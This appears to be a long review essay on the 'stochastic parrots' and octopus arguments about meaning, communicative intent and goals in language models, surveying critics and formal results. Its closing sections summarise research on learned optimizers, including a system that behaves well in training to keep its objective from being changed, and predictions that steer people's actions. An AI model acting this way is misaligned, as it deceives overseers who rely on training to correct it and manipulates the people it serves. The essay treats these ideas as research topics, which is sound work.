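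However, the training data and the scoring rule determine which outputs get rewarded, not how the network produces them. Suppose the training text includes a swindler's letters to a widow. A network will predict the next letter better if it somehow keeps track of what the swindler wants and what the widow has come to believe, even though it has never swindled or written to anyone. Similarly, GPT-3 could do some addition, although an argument that it could not add because its training had never included adding would have looked about as good as the argument about sharing thoughts.

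A defender can reply that one can add using symbols alone, whereas communicating takes a second party. This is a good defense of the claim that language models lack communicative intent. The swindler example shows only that a network might represent somebody else's intent, just as a novelist can know what a murderer wants without wanting it herself. But the reply doesn't support the denial of a world model, because a hermit who had never spoken to anyone could still have an excellent model of the world. It also does little to support the denial of a reader model, because the octopus learned to predict what would satisfy A by eavesdropping, long before he sent her a message.

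The reason given in 2021 supports the denial of intent fairly well, but it hardly supports the denials of a world model and a reader model. The denial of a world model has to rest on the older claim that form carries too little information, and the denial of a reader model needs an argument that the paper doesn't provide. The remark about the machine's inability adds little. If it means that the system has no thoughts to share, it assumes what it was supposed to prove. If it means that the system cannot reach a listener, it stopped being true once companies put language models into chatbots.

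Chatbots also complicate the claim about training. In an El Español interview, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible replies. She mentions this to explain why the systems sound human, but it also means that part of the training text was written to serve as the system's half of a conversation. Developers then train the network further on people's ratings of its answers, so at that stage readers' reactions to its output change the network.

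"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denies that a language model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, finds the third denial the hardest to accept, because a whole industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. That doesn't mean a chatbot shares thoughts with anybody, and Salvaggio thinks the text passes on the intent of the company that built the model. But the paper's reasoning was about systems trained only to predict strings, so anyone who applies it to a chatbot needs a further argument about the effect of training on people's ratings.

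### Who answers for the text?

A company can place a language model inside a larger program that keeps its output cheerful, for example, or on the subject of shoes. Researchers call this controlled generation. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues say that this is not the same as communicative intent, even though the text serves a purpose that somebody chose. They suggest telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced".

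Being accountable for the truth of what one says is an odd test of intent. A three-year-old who announces that there is a lion in the garden wants her parents to believe her, or at least to play along, but nobody holds her accountable for whether it is true. Requests are also a problem for this test. If Ana asks Ben to close the window, she has an intent, but her request is neither true nor false.

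Accountability can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose a shoe shop's chatbot promises free returns and the law makes the shop honour the promise. If parliament then repeals that law, the shop is no longer accountable, although the network hasn't changed. It would be strange to conclude that the same promise had a communicative intent behind it before the repeal but not after. Any measurement of the network would give the same result in both cases, so experiments on the inside of a model can't decide whether it passes this test.

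The footnote makes more sense as a point about the text than about the network. A departure board at a railway station has no intentions, but the railway uses it to inform passengers, who can complain to the railway if it is wrong. Text from a language model often has nobody in the railway's position. Even the shoe shop, which has to honour the promise, did not mean that sentence if no one there had read it before the customer did. Bender and colleagues offer accountability only as one clear way to draw the distinction, not as a definition of intent.

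"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that accountability matters to what words mean as well as to whether they are true, and quotes the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them". "This mattress will last twenty years" is worth more from a friend who has owned one for nineteen years than from the person selling it. A language model's text has no speaker whose knowledge and motives a reader can take into account, and the reader is likely to imagine one. The paper treats machine translation as a slightly different case, because the original writer did intend something. The danger in translation is that readers take a fluent mistake for what that writer meant.

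Bender and Inie (2026) make a similar point in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They object even to saying that a system makes mistakes, and argue that describing a system as an agent hides the responsibility of the people who build and use it. This is a reason to choose words carefully whether or not the system has intentions, because an employer may have to answer for what an employee tells customers even though the employee has intentions of her own.

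### The rest of the paper, and Goldberg's criticism

The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and its earlier sections are mostly about the problems with making them bigger. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues also doubt that a huge dataset is necessarily diverse. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another study found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in the same training data. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much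 text as they can afford to document.

These arguments don't depend on the three denials. A model with intentions would use just as much electricity, and could pick up the same prejudices from the same web pages. Bender and colleagues use the denials to explain what happens to readers, who may take a prejudiced sentence for the considered view of some person or organisation.

Yoav Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of the paper's content but made two complaints. First, he argued that none of its concerns was really about size, because a small model can also be wasteful, opaque and trained on bad data. Some of the largest models in the paper's own list needed less computation than smaller ones. He feared that readers would conclude that small models were safe. Second, he objected that the paper took political positions without presenting them as such. He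 wanted it to acknowledge that a model might properly reflect language as people use it, including slurs. A model that had never encountered a slur could not help detect one, and a historian might want a model that kept all the biases of a body of old texts.

He did not dispute the denials. "Smaller models are also stochastic parrots", he wrote, which fits the 2020 argument, in which the quantity of text makes no difference. But he went too far in saying that none of the paper's concerns was about model size. Bender and colleagues cite a study which found that personal information in the training data is easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones. The danger to readers also grows with size, to the extent that bigger models write more convincingly. An n-gram model's text stops making sense after a few words, so it doesn't fool readers for long.

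According to Goldberg, Timnit Gebru replied on social media that she and her co-authors counted the training data as part of a model's size. He responded that the paper shows only that large datasets are not *enough* for quality, not that they are bad. A commenter named Mark argued that size affects how well people can understand a model. He said that if a model with 100 parameters wrote as well as GPT-3, researchers could probably work out how. Others said that the paper described what can go wrong and did not prescribe how every model must behave. Goldberg added a note granting that someone who read the paper this way could agree with nearly everything he had said.

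The longest exchange was between Goldberg and a commenter who accused him of treating web text as if it were the world. Goldberg answered that he had meant only that Reddit text reflects how people write on Reddit. He also conceded that current models probably did not reflect even that accurately, since they overrepresent what is common and underrepresent what is rare. All this concerned which text to train on and what to do about its biases.

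Michael Lissack had published a harsher attack, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), twelve days before Goldberg's. He objected to the stochastic-parrots paper's ethics and its handling of evidence. Goldberg said his own arguments about politics were somewhat different, and that he did not fully agree with some of Lissack's.

### What the authors say the phrase means now

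Gwendolyn Rak interviewed Bender about the paper for IEEE Spectrum in June 2026. According to a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026), the phrase describes systems that produce fluent language without understanding it, and the paper covered much more than the phrase suggests. The 2021 paper applied the phrase only to language models, which Bender distinguishes from other things called AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. People also use the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of faces, which "stochastic parrots" does not describe.

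Margaret Mitchell drew a similar line in a 2026 essay, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. According to David Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the different arguments people make with the phrase, Mitchell does not count whole AI systems as stochastic parrots, and she defends the phrase as a way to discourage people from treating AI as human. Manheim agrees that people do this too readily, but he doubts that the phrase was originally a warning against it, and finds that warning in the paper's next paragraph. The sentence that contains the phrase does describe how a model works, not how people react to it. But the sentences just before it are about readers who find intent where there is none, so the paper supports Mitchell's reading more than Manheim allows.

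Some people in the AI industry have replied that humans are stochastic parrots too, since everyone picks up phrases from other people. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender accepts that people reuse phrases, but says they do it because the phrases are meaningful to them, and "with communicative intent". Her answer depends almost entirely on the claim that language models lack such intent, because if recombining familiar phrases were enough to make something a stochastic parrot, humans would be parrots too.

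Bender has not softened the denials in recent interviews. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), where she was interviewed with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she says that language models manipulate only form and that readers reflexively look for an author's intention. When El Español asked about people's tendency to humanise chatbots, she said that the mind they imagine behind the text does not exist. She objected to chatbots that say "I" and to the moving dots that suggest somebody is typing.

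Chatbots can now also look things up. Salvaggio considers one that checks whether a train has left the station, and thinks this changes little about meaning because the answer reaches the model as more text. But when the train is late, the text in the timetable feed changes, and so does the chatbot's answer. A model with only its training text has no such connection to today's trains. The connection doesn't show whether the chatbot intends to inform anyone, but it makes it harder to maintain that the words depend only on other words.

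## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Since 2020, linguists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have replied to Bender and Koller's claim that a text-only model cannot learn meaning. Some reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a link between language and something outside it. Others accept that words need such a link, but argue that a language model's words already have one or that a good enough learner could find it. A few have tried to work out mathematically how much of a text's meaning can be inferred from the text alone.

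### Three towns

Suppose a learner who has never seen a map reads that Ashby is 3 miles from Barton, Barton is 4 miles from Colby, and Colby is 5 miles from Ashby. Only one shape fits these distances, a triangle with a right angle at Barton, because 3² + 4² = 5². The learner can also work out that a straight road from Ashby to Colby would pass 2.4 miles from Barton, a distance not stated in the text.

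But the learner doesn't know where any of the towns is, because the distances stay the same if you slide the triangle across the country, turn it round or flip it over. If the learner doesn't know how long a mile is, the triangle's size is unknown too. The learner has the *structure* of the three towns, meaning the relations among them, but lacks *anchoring*, a tie between the names and particular places. A little anchoring would narrow the possibilities a lot, though. Once somebody points out Ashby and Barton on the ground, Colby can only be in one of two spots, and one more hint settles which.

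Text supplies a lot of structure, and Bender and Koller acknowledge that BERT had learned some of it. The open questions are whether structure is already part of meaning and whether text could also supply the anchoring.

Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* describes a similar problem with colours. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales, from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of those six words means. He then follows the cable ashore, and A shows him what the ends of each scale look like. He can now pick out something lavender, though he has never been shown the colour. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

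Bender and Koller could reply that O had learned no meanings before he landed, since he couldn't have picked out a single colour. This is hard to square with the reverse case, in which someone first sees what "light" and "warm" mean and later reads where lavender lies on those scales. That person has learned the word from reading, as people often do, and Michael points out that O ends up with the same knowledge from the same information. In the conference discussion of the 2020 paper, Bender accepted that a "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner a long way, although Michael wasn't sure she meant a long way towards understanding.

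### Meaning as a place among other concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill think that meaning consists mostly of structure. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they object that the octopus test assumes that reference, the connection between a word and the things it picks out, determines what the word means. But many meaningful expressions pick out nothing. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, and nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but we know immediately what each would be.

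Piantadosi and Hill make the same point about ordinary objects. A country could make postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. You know what a stamp is without having considered these possibilities, so your knowledge can't be a list of the things the word covers. Roughly, you know that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call *conceptual role theory*, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the formula *f = ma*. Few people who use the formula could explain what force and mass ultimately are, but it relates force, mass and acceleration to each other, and nobody thinks it is meaningless.

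If they are right, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". What a model means would also depend on how its internal states relate to each other, so nobody could determine it from the training data alone. This contradicts the 2020 thesis's claim to hold a priori. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick likewise argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the question by studying a model's representations, and not by thought experiment alone.

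Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these relations because people's concepts produced it, just as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. They also cite a 1980 result by Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them over time. This doesn't prove that text is rich enough, but it suggests that intuition, which the octopus argument relies on here, is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from a record that looks thin.

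Bender and Koller have two good answers. First, the perpetual motion machine is no problem for them, because they define meaning by what speakers want to convey, which may concern imaginary worlds, and they never required every word to have an object. Second, a concept's role only leads to things in the world if some of the neighbouring concepts are already tied to them. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relations "allows you to determine the reference" of a word. That works for someone who can recognise a letter, but a learner to whom "letter" and "payment" are also just words only gets more words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a similar problem for theories that define meaning by the inferences a word allows, since even these need some contact with the world, as when somebody points at an animal and calls it a cat.

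Piantadosi and Hill don't really deny this. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and grant that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. So they claim only that a text-only model has some of the meaning. If meaning comes in parts, as the case of lavender suggests, that claim is enough to counter the thesis that such a model has no way to learn any meaning.

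Piantadosi and Hill's theory has less effect on the 2021 paper's argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) claims that the stochastic-parrot argument works only with a Gricean, referential conception of meaning. This is true of the part about word meaning, but a model that had learned what "stamp" means could still lack communicative intent. Piantadosi and Hill credit models with a "semantic" intent because the models' words arise from internal states that have conceptual roles. This is a much weaker notion than Grice's, because it doesn't involve a hearer. They also think models probably do some implicit planning of what a sentence will achieve, which would be closer to what Bender and colleagues denied.

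### More than one kind of understanding

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, also reject Bender and Koller's 2020 definitions, arguing that "understanding" covers a family of abilities with no single thing in common. Suppose somebody carrying heavy boxes comes towards you and calls out "Door!" If you answer "Yes, it is", you have missed the request, but you know what a door is. If you take the boxes instead of opening the door, you have misunderstood the request but still helped. Someone else might show understanding by using the word correctly in an essay. Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering the speaker's intent, which is only one of these abilities. Sahlgren and Carlsson think that text can teach the ability to use words coherently with other words, and they see no reason not to count this as real understanding.

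They also try to show that the definition has an absurd consequence. A simple, even fully scripted, program that books restaurant tables by phone sorts what it hears into a short list of intents. By Bender and Koller's standard, they argue, this program would understand language more fully than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading comprehension. The program does have a tiny piece of the relation between expressions and intents, because its developers put it there, and Bender and Koller could accept that. But their definition doesn't make handling a few restaurant phrases a "fuller" understanding, and they can admit that the language model is more useful.

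Sahlgren and Carlsson raise a more serious objection about the information in text. They argue that if intents affect what people write, a learner can observe those effects and learn from them. Bender and Koller had already agreed that intents shape text, but they deny that a learner can recover the intents from those effects. On this question, Sahlgren and Carlsson offer less than Piantadosi and Hill do with their example of the moon.

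They do concede that a purely textual model couldn't recognise a bear, and that a language model "has no will or intent of its own" and produces text only when someone prompts it. So they reject the 2020 thesis but accept something close to the 2021 denial of communicative intent.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) takes the more radical position, following the linguist Witold Mańczak, that a language is the totality of its texts. It rejects "grounded meaning" as a demand that comes from the critics' own theories. A good model of the texts is then a good model of the language. But this follows from the definition alone, so it doesn't help decide whether the octopus could connect the word "coconut" to an actual coconut.

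### Peano and the ants

One can also accept that meaning requires reference and argue that a language model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants wandering through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile, your friend Luke texts you the same words. He has just read the sentence somewhere and has never heard anything else about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have not said anything about anyone.

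Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word's history determines what it refers to. Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, so he refers to Peano. This is the *externalist* view of reference, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have still said something false, because their word "beech" refers to whatever the experts call a beech.

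Language models also got the word "Peano" from text whose history leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that the models receive only form. They argue that the models receive forms with a history, which can determine what a word refers to whether or not the word's user has access to that history. In the case of the three towns, the name "Ashby" refers to Ashby even if the reader could never find the place, because the people who named the town and wrote about it connected the name to it.

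Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, which they call a tricky question. They find it encouraging that chatbots use language with people in fairly ordinary ways. They also set aside whether the model *itself* refers to anything, as a speaker does.

Bender and Koller can accept nearly all of this, because they were asking what a system can learn. A photocopy of Luke's message also contains a name that refers to Peano, but the photocopier hasn't learned anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge this difference in a footnote. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words can refer to things, unlike the ants' tracks, and a reader who takes a model's sentence to be about Peano isn't inventing the reference. This matters for the stochastic-parrots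 paper, which attributes much of the coherence of such text to its readers. It doesn't show that the model knows who Peano was or what a coconut is.

The second difficulty concerns intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Kripke himself, a speaker who borrows a name needs a *deferential intention*, an intention to use it for whatever the others use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of the view that reference requires intentions. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he still refers to Peano. Kripke's requirement is much weaker, and Luke easily meets it, but a language model doesn't if it has no intentions of any kind. The community-use reply would then depend on the denial of intent being wrong, so it can't be used as an independent argument against that denial.

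### Placing the names without being told

The Danish computer scientist Anders Søgaard went further in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), arguing that a learner can probably work out from raw text what words refer to. He reasoned that the statistics of which concepts occur together are fairly stable across languages, and between language and images, because people everywhere talk about the same world.

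The three towns show how this could work. Suppose the learner gets a map with dots but no names. If only one set of three dots lies 3, 4 and 5 miles apart, the learner can work out which town is which without anyone pointing to them. Barton must be the dot at the right angle, Ashby the one 3 miles from it, and Colby the other. This depends on the triangle being irregular. If all three towns were 5 miles apart, there would be six equally good ways to put the names on the dots. A whole language has very many words in very uneven relations to one another, so it may well be irregular enough. Piantadosi and Hill cite some encouraging evidence from colour words, where a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour.

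But the learner needed a map, and a model trained only on text has no second structure to match against the structure of that text. When researchers compare the model's words with images, the researchers supply the images. Bender and Koller can therefore say that Søgaard has described an easy way to add grounding. This reply would save their main thesis, but they would have to give up their claim about the model with uncaptioned photographs.

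### What assertions can teach

The remaining replies concern how much information text contains. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argued in an October 2020 blog post that there was no reason to think language models could not achieve understanding. He and Michael both drew attention to assertions, such as the unit tests in Java code. People who describe the world also mostly try to say true things, so ordinary text reflects some facts about what its expressions mean. Michael added that code can reveal meaning without asserting anything. Programmers who pick an item from a list by its number almost always use a number within the list's length, and a model might work out some arithmetic from such regularities. He also warned that if programmers have systematic habits in choosing what to test, a learner may be unable to separate those habits from the rules of the language.

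In a later interview with Luohan Academy, Chris Potts said that models seemed to be learning a mapping from words to human concepts. But he was talking about systems that had also learned from people's ratings of their answers, so his remark is weak evidence about text-only models.

How much could a learner get from assertions if it had as many as it wanted? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. The Goldberg here is Yoav Goldberg, who also criticised the stochastic-parrots paper. They imagine a learner with access to an *assertion oracle*, a device that compares any two expressions e and e′ in any context κ, where the context is the text to the left and right of them:

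ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle returns 1 for 2+2 and 4, and 0 for 2+2 and 5, but never reveals the value itself. The learner has to label every expression after a finite number of questions. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then determine from two expressions' labels and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner can *emulate* a class of languages if this works without error for every language in the class.

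Merrill and colleagues first consider *strongly transparent* languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, 2+6 has the value 8 both on its own and when +4 follows it. In such a language, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and use the position of the first match as the label. For 2+2 it tries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and stops at 4. For 1+3 it also stops at 4, so both expressions get the same label. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

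Here again, the learner gets structure without anchoring. In a language that looked the same but doubled every value, 2+2 and 4 would both be worth 8. The oracle would give the same answers, so the learner would assign the same labels. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is reference to things in the world, an ungrounded system plainly doesn't have it. They ask whether it could at least behave as though it did.

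Most languages are not strongly transparent. In Python, x+6 equals 8 after x = 2 and 9 after x = 3. The learner may still succeed in such a language, since the context shows what x is. But Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages where the learner's task is impossible. Each language has a constant M, either a whole number or infinity, that no text in the language reveals. The programs check whether various numbers n are less than M, and the learner has to work out when the result equals True.

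Suppose the learner asks the oracle about n = 10, n = 100 and n = 1,000, and gets a yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. These two languages differ on n = 5,000, which is less than infinity but not less than 1,001. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it must give the same labels, which will be wrong for one of the languages. Whatever finite list of numbers it tries, M could be just above the largest. The task is therefore *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can emulate every language in the family, however fast the computer.

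The result depends on allowing M to be infinite. If M were always finite, the learner could count upwards until the answer changed. If nobody ever used a number above 1,000, it could learn all it needed in about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. Anyone who knows M can easily run all the programs, and Merrill and colleagues compare M to the key to a code.

Merrill and colleagues take the theorem to strengthen Bender and Koller's case. It does refute the idea that enough assertions must always suffice for perfect emulation. But M is unlike the meaning of "coconut", because a person who could see, handle things and talk to others would be just as stuck if nobody told her what M was. Merrill and colleagues also note that the theorem would still hold if the oracle revealed what speakers intended. So the theorem can't show that a text-only learner fails *because* it has no access to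 intents, which was Bender and Koller's explanation. Its standard for emulation also allows no mistakes, and Merrill and colleagues suggest a more tolerant one for future work.

Neither of the paper's results transfers easily to English. The positive result requires a language without words such as "it" and "that", and a learner who can ask about anything and always gets a correct answer. Real text contains only the assertions people chose to write, and some of them are false. Merrill and colleagues say that their negative result proves nothing about natural languages, though they expect the extra complexity of natural languages to make the learner's task harder.

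### What people leave unsaid

Text might also carry information about meaning in what people don't write. One sentence *entails* another if the first cannot be true without the second being true. "Ana has a red bicycle" entails "Ana has a bicycle". A cooperative speaker who has just said the first has no reason to add the second, since it tells the listener nothing new. If everyone spoke this way, a sentence would appear less often than usual right after one that entails it.

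William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) that which sentences entail which can be recovered from the probabilities of texts alone, if the writers are cooperative in the way Grice described and the model has learned those probabilities perfectly. Roughly, a sentence entailed by the one before it adds as little as a repeated sentence would, and the probabilities reflect this.

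Real writers repeat themselves and real models are imperfect, so in 2024 Merrill, Linzen and other colleagues tested the idea on actual language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* Scores of this kind picked out entailments imperfectly but well above chance on many datasets. However, the pattern that signalled entailment was the opposite of the one the theory predicted. The researchers suspected that the theory had underestimated how often people are redundant on purpose, such as when explaining something or drawing a conclusion.

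So the models' probabilities do contain information about entailment, but the 2022 account of how it gets there is at best incomplete. This is more awkward for Bender and Koller than the oracle's arithmetic, because linguists usually regard entailment as a central part of conventional meaning, which they had also said a text-only model could not learn. They can still reply that entailment only relates sentences to other sentences, while conventional meaning has to be interpreted in terms of the world.

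### What researchers in the field believed

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether respondents agreed that some generative model "trained only on text", given enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, or answer that the question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. There was no neutral option.

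The survey by Michael and colleagues was completed by 480 people, and the results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Those 327 were about 5% of everyone who qualified, and they split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language.

The survey overrepresented researchers from the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and underrepresented researchers from China and India. It also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure what the field thinks now.

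The wording of the statement matters at least as much, because it was about what some model *could* do, not about any existing one, and it did not define "non-trivial". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had set out several rival accounts of understanding that respondents might have had in mind. On one, understanding means retrieving the right internal structures in response to language. On another, it requires no internal representations, and truth and reference are not fundamental. Someone who agreed with Piantadosi and Hill could accept the statement, and someone who thought that understanding requires anchoring could reject it, even if both expected the same text from the same model.

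## Does a system without communicative intent also lack goals?

A communicative intent is a kind of goal, because anyone who has one is trying to bring something about in a hearer. A system with communicative intent therefore has at least one goal, but a system without that intent may still have other goals.

A chess engine has a goal but no communicative intent. It searches through possible sequences of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best position it can force. If the opponent tries something new, the engine changes its moves, and they still tend towards a win. Winning is its goal because its behaviour is organised around winning. But the engine means nothing by moving its bishop, and an attack on the queen works equally well whether or not the opponent sees any intention behind it.

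An opponent trying to guess the engine's next move should ask what would help the engine win, and can ignore what its programmers are like. The programmers may play far worse than the engine and have no idea why a particular move is good. Both points count against the objection that the goal belongs to the programmers and the engine is only their instrument.

### What the two papers say about goals

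Bender and Koller start from people's purposes in talking. They write that people don't talk "for the joy of moving our articulators", but to tell someone something, ask for something or just socialise. All these purposes involve another person. They don't ask whether a system trained on text could have any other kind of purpose.

In the 2021 paper's discussion of language understanding and stochastic parrots, "goals" refers to what researchers and their field are trying to achieve. The paper comes closest to denying that a model has goals when it describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language. A system that only assembled text haphazardly would have no goals, because its text would not be directed at any outcome. But Bender and colleagues add that the stitching follows probabilities and makes no reference to meaning. A chess engine pursues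 a win without reference to meaning, so this description does not rule out goals. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that a language model cannot pursue anything is attributing to it a claim it does not make.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that language models have communicative intent because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This reasoning does not extend to goals, since a chess engine's training didn't include that either, and we can still describe the engine as trying to win. A better argument against communicative intent is that training rewarded only correct predictions. It applies only partly to goals, because training favours anything that improves the predictions. Suppose a network learns to predict the written records of chess games. Strong players tend to make strong moves, so the network may predict better if it searches for strong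 moves. But it would have to search on behalf of White on one move and Black on the next, so it would be odd to say that the network is trying to win.

### Where Bender draws the line

In the lecture *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) asked whether computers can have communicative intent. She worked through a series of examples and said that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity" for it and that some language systems have none.

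A sign that says "Dogs must be carried" has no communicative intent, because it is a piece of metal with no moving parts. It represents the intent of the people who put it up. A calculator can answer different questions, but Bender thinks it probably still represents only people's intent to provide accurate answers according to a system of rules. A flight-request program, of a kind that dates from about 1990, asks travellers for the details it needs and looks up suitable flights in a database. Here she lists two intents, to obtain those details and to provide information about the flights. For ELIZA, the conversation program of 1966, she suggests an intent to produce text that is engaging and on topic, but adds a question mark. She calls this intent tenuous and too far removed from the standing meaning of ELIZA's text.

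Both programs are simple, so Bender's distinction between them doesn't depend on how clever they are. The flight program's question about where you want to go requests exactly the information it needs to find flights. When ELIZA's question is about your mother, the program uses your answer only to produce another line, and a question about your garden would have kept the conversation going just as well. Bender therefore seems to count a system's aim as a communicative intent only if it fits what the words conventionally mean.

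This is a much easier test than Grice's, since the flight program doesn't rely on travellers to recognise an intention. It also isn't clear why the calculator merely represents its designers' intent while the flight program has its own, when people built both for a purpose.

In *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution*, Bender (2024) also considered what she called untethered generation, where nobody controls the specific content. Her examples included GPT-3 posting on Reddit and a New York City chatbot that gave false information about the law. She asked what communicative intent such a machine has, "if any", and suggested engagement without commitment to content, or providing a plausible continuation. Providing a plausible continuation is the task a language model was trained on. That task doesn't involve a hearer, so if it is the system's aim at all, it is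 a goal but not a communicative intent.

Another of Bender's examples is advertising whose wording depended on whether the name in a search sounded African-American or white. She asked what intent the machine, or the company behind it, might have. One possible intent she gave was to elicit behaviour from viewers in order to choose among versions of the advertisement. A program can do this by showing several versions and keeping the one that people click on most. Such a program has a goal that concerns readers and uses words to pursue it, but it would work the same way if the words were nonsense that people happened to click on.

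The lectures also treat accountability more carefully than the 2021 footnote did. Linguists call the things a person is on record as having said their *public commitments*. In Bender's example, A is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. When A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, B replies, "I didn't say that." B is committed to the claim that it is raining, but the advice was A's own conclusion. A person whose public commitments turn out to be false was either lying or misinformed. With a machine, somebody has to decide who made the commitment. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement fare policy that its chatbot had produced, although the airline had never intended to make that commitment.

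Bender also asked whether computers can recognise people's intents. She says a calculator can to a limited extent, because it responds to the user's wish to know the value of an expression. The flight program can within the range of actions it is able to take, but ChatGPT cannot. Her answers rank a scripted telephone program above a language model, which Sahlgren and Carlsson had considered absurd. But she also says that an agent limited to pre-programmed intents cannot take full part in a conversation, so she does not rank the flight program very high.

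### Goals that nobody programmed

In all these examples, any purpose the machine serves comes from the people who built or use it, whereas alignment researchers were worried about purposes that nobody gave it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess engine fits this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

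Training is also a search, for parameters that score well. Like the bottle cap, the resulting network may do its job without searching for anything. But training could produce a *learned optimizer*, a network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favoured organisms that left descendants and eventually produced people, who make plans and sometimes use contraception to avoid having children. A learned optimizer's objective may similarly differ from the one its developers trained it on.

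Their argument shows that a learned optimizer is possible, but not how likely one is in any given system. They expected search to be more useful when tasks vary widely, because it is then harder to store a good response to each one. The variety of the web doesn't by itself show that a network trained on it uses search. Their definition is also narrower than the ordinary idea of a goal. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees without searching through plans. So even proof that a language model contains no learned optimizer would not show that it has no goals.

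If a network acquired an objective that its developers never chose, Bender's account of the calculator would not fit it, because the objective would not represent anybody's intent. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a system that knows it is in training and behaves well so that nobody will change its objective. Its plan would depend on how people interpret its behaviour, but the plan would work only if they did not recognise it. By Grice's conditions, then, the system would not mean anything by behaving well.

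### Predictions that make themselves true

Abram Demski questioned whether a system that only makes predictions is safe from these problems in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a machine built to predict things. A prediction can affect what it predicts. Suppose such a machine announces that a certain bank will fail, and the bank then fails because customers withdraw their money. If training rewards accuracy, it rewards this prediction as much as one that had no effect on events. The machine might come to make predictions that steer people towards outcomes it can easily foresee, although its developers only asked for accuracy.

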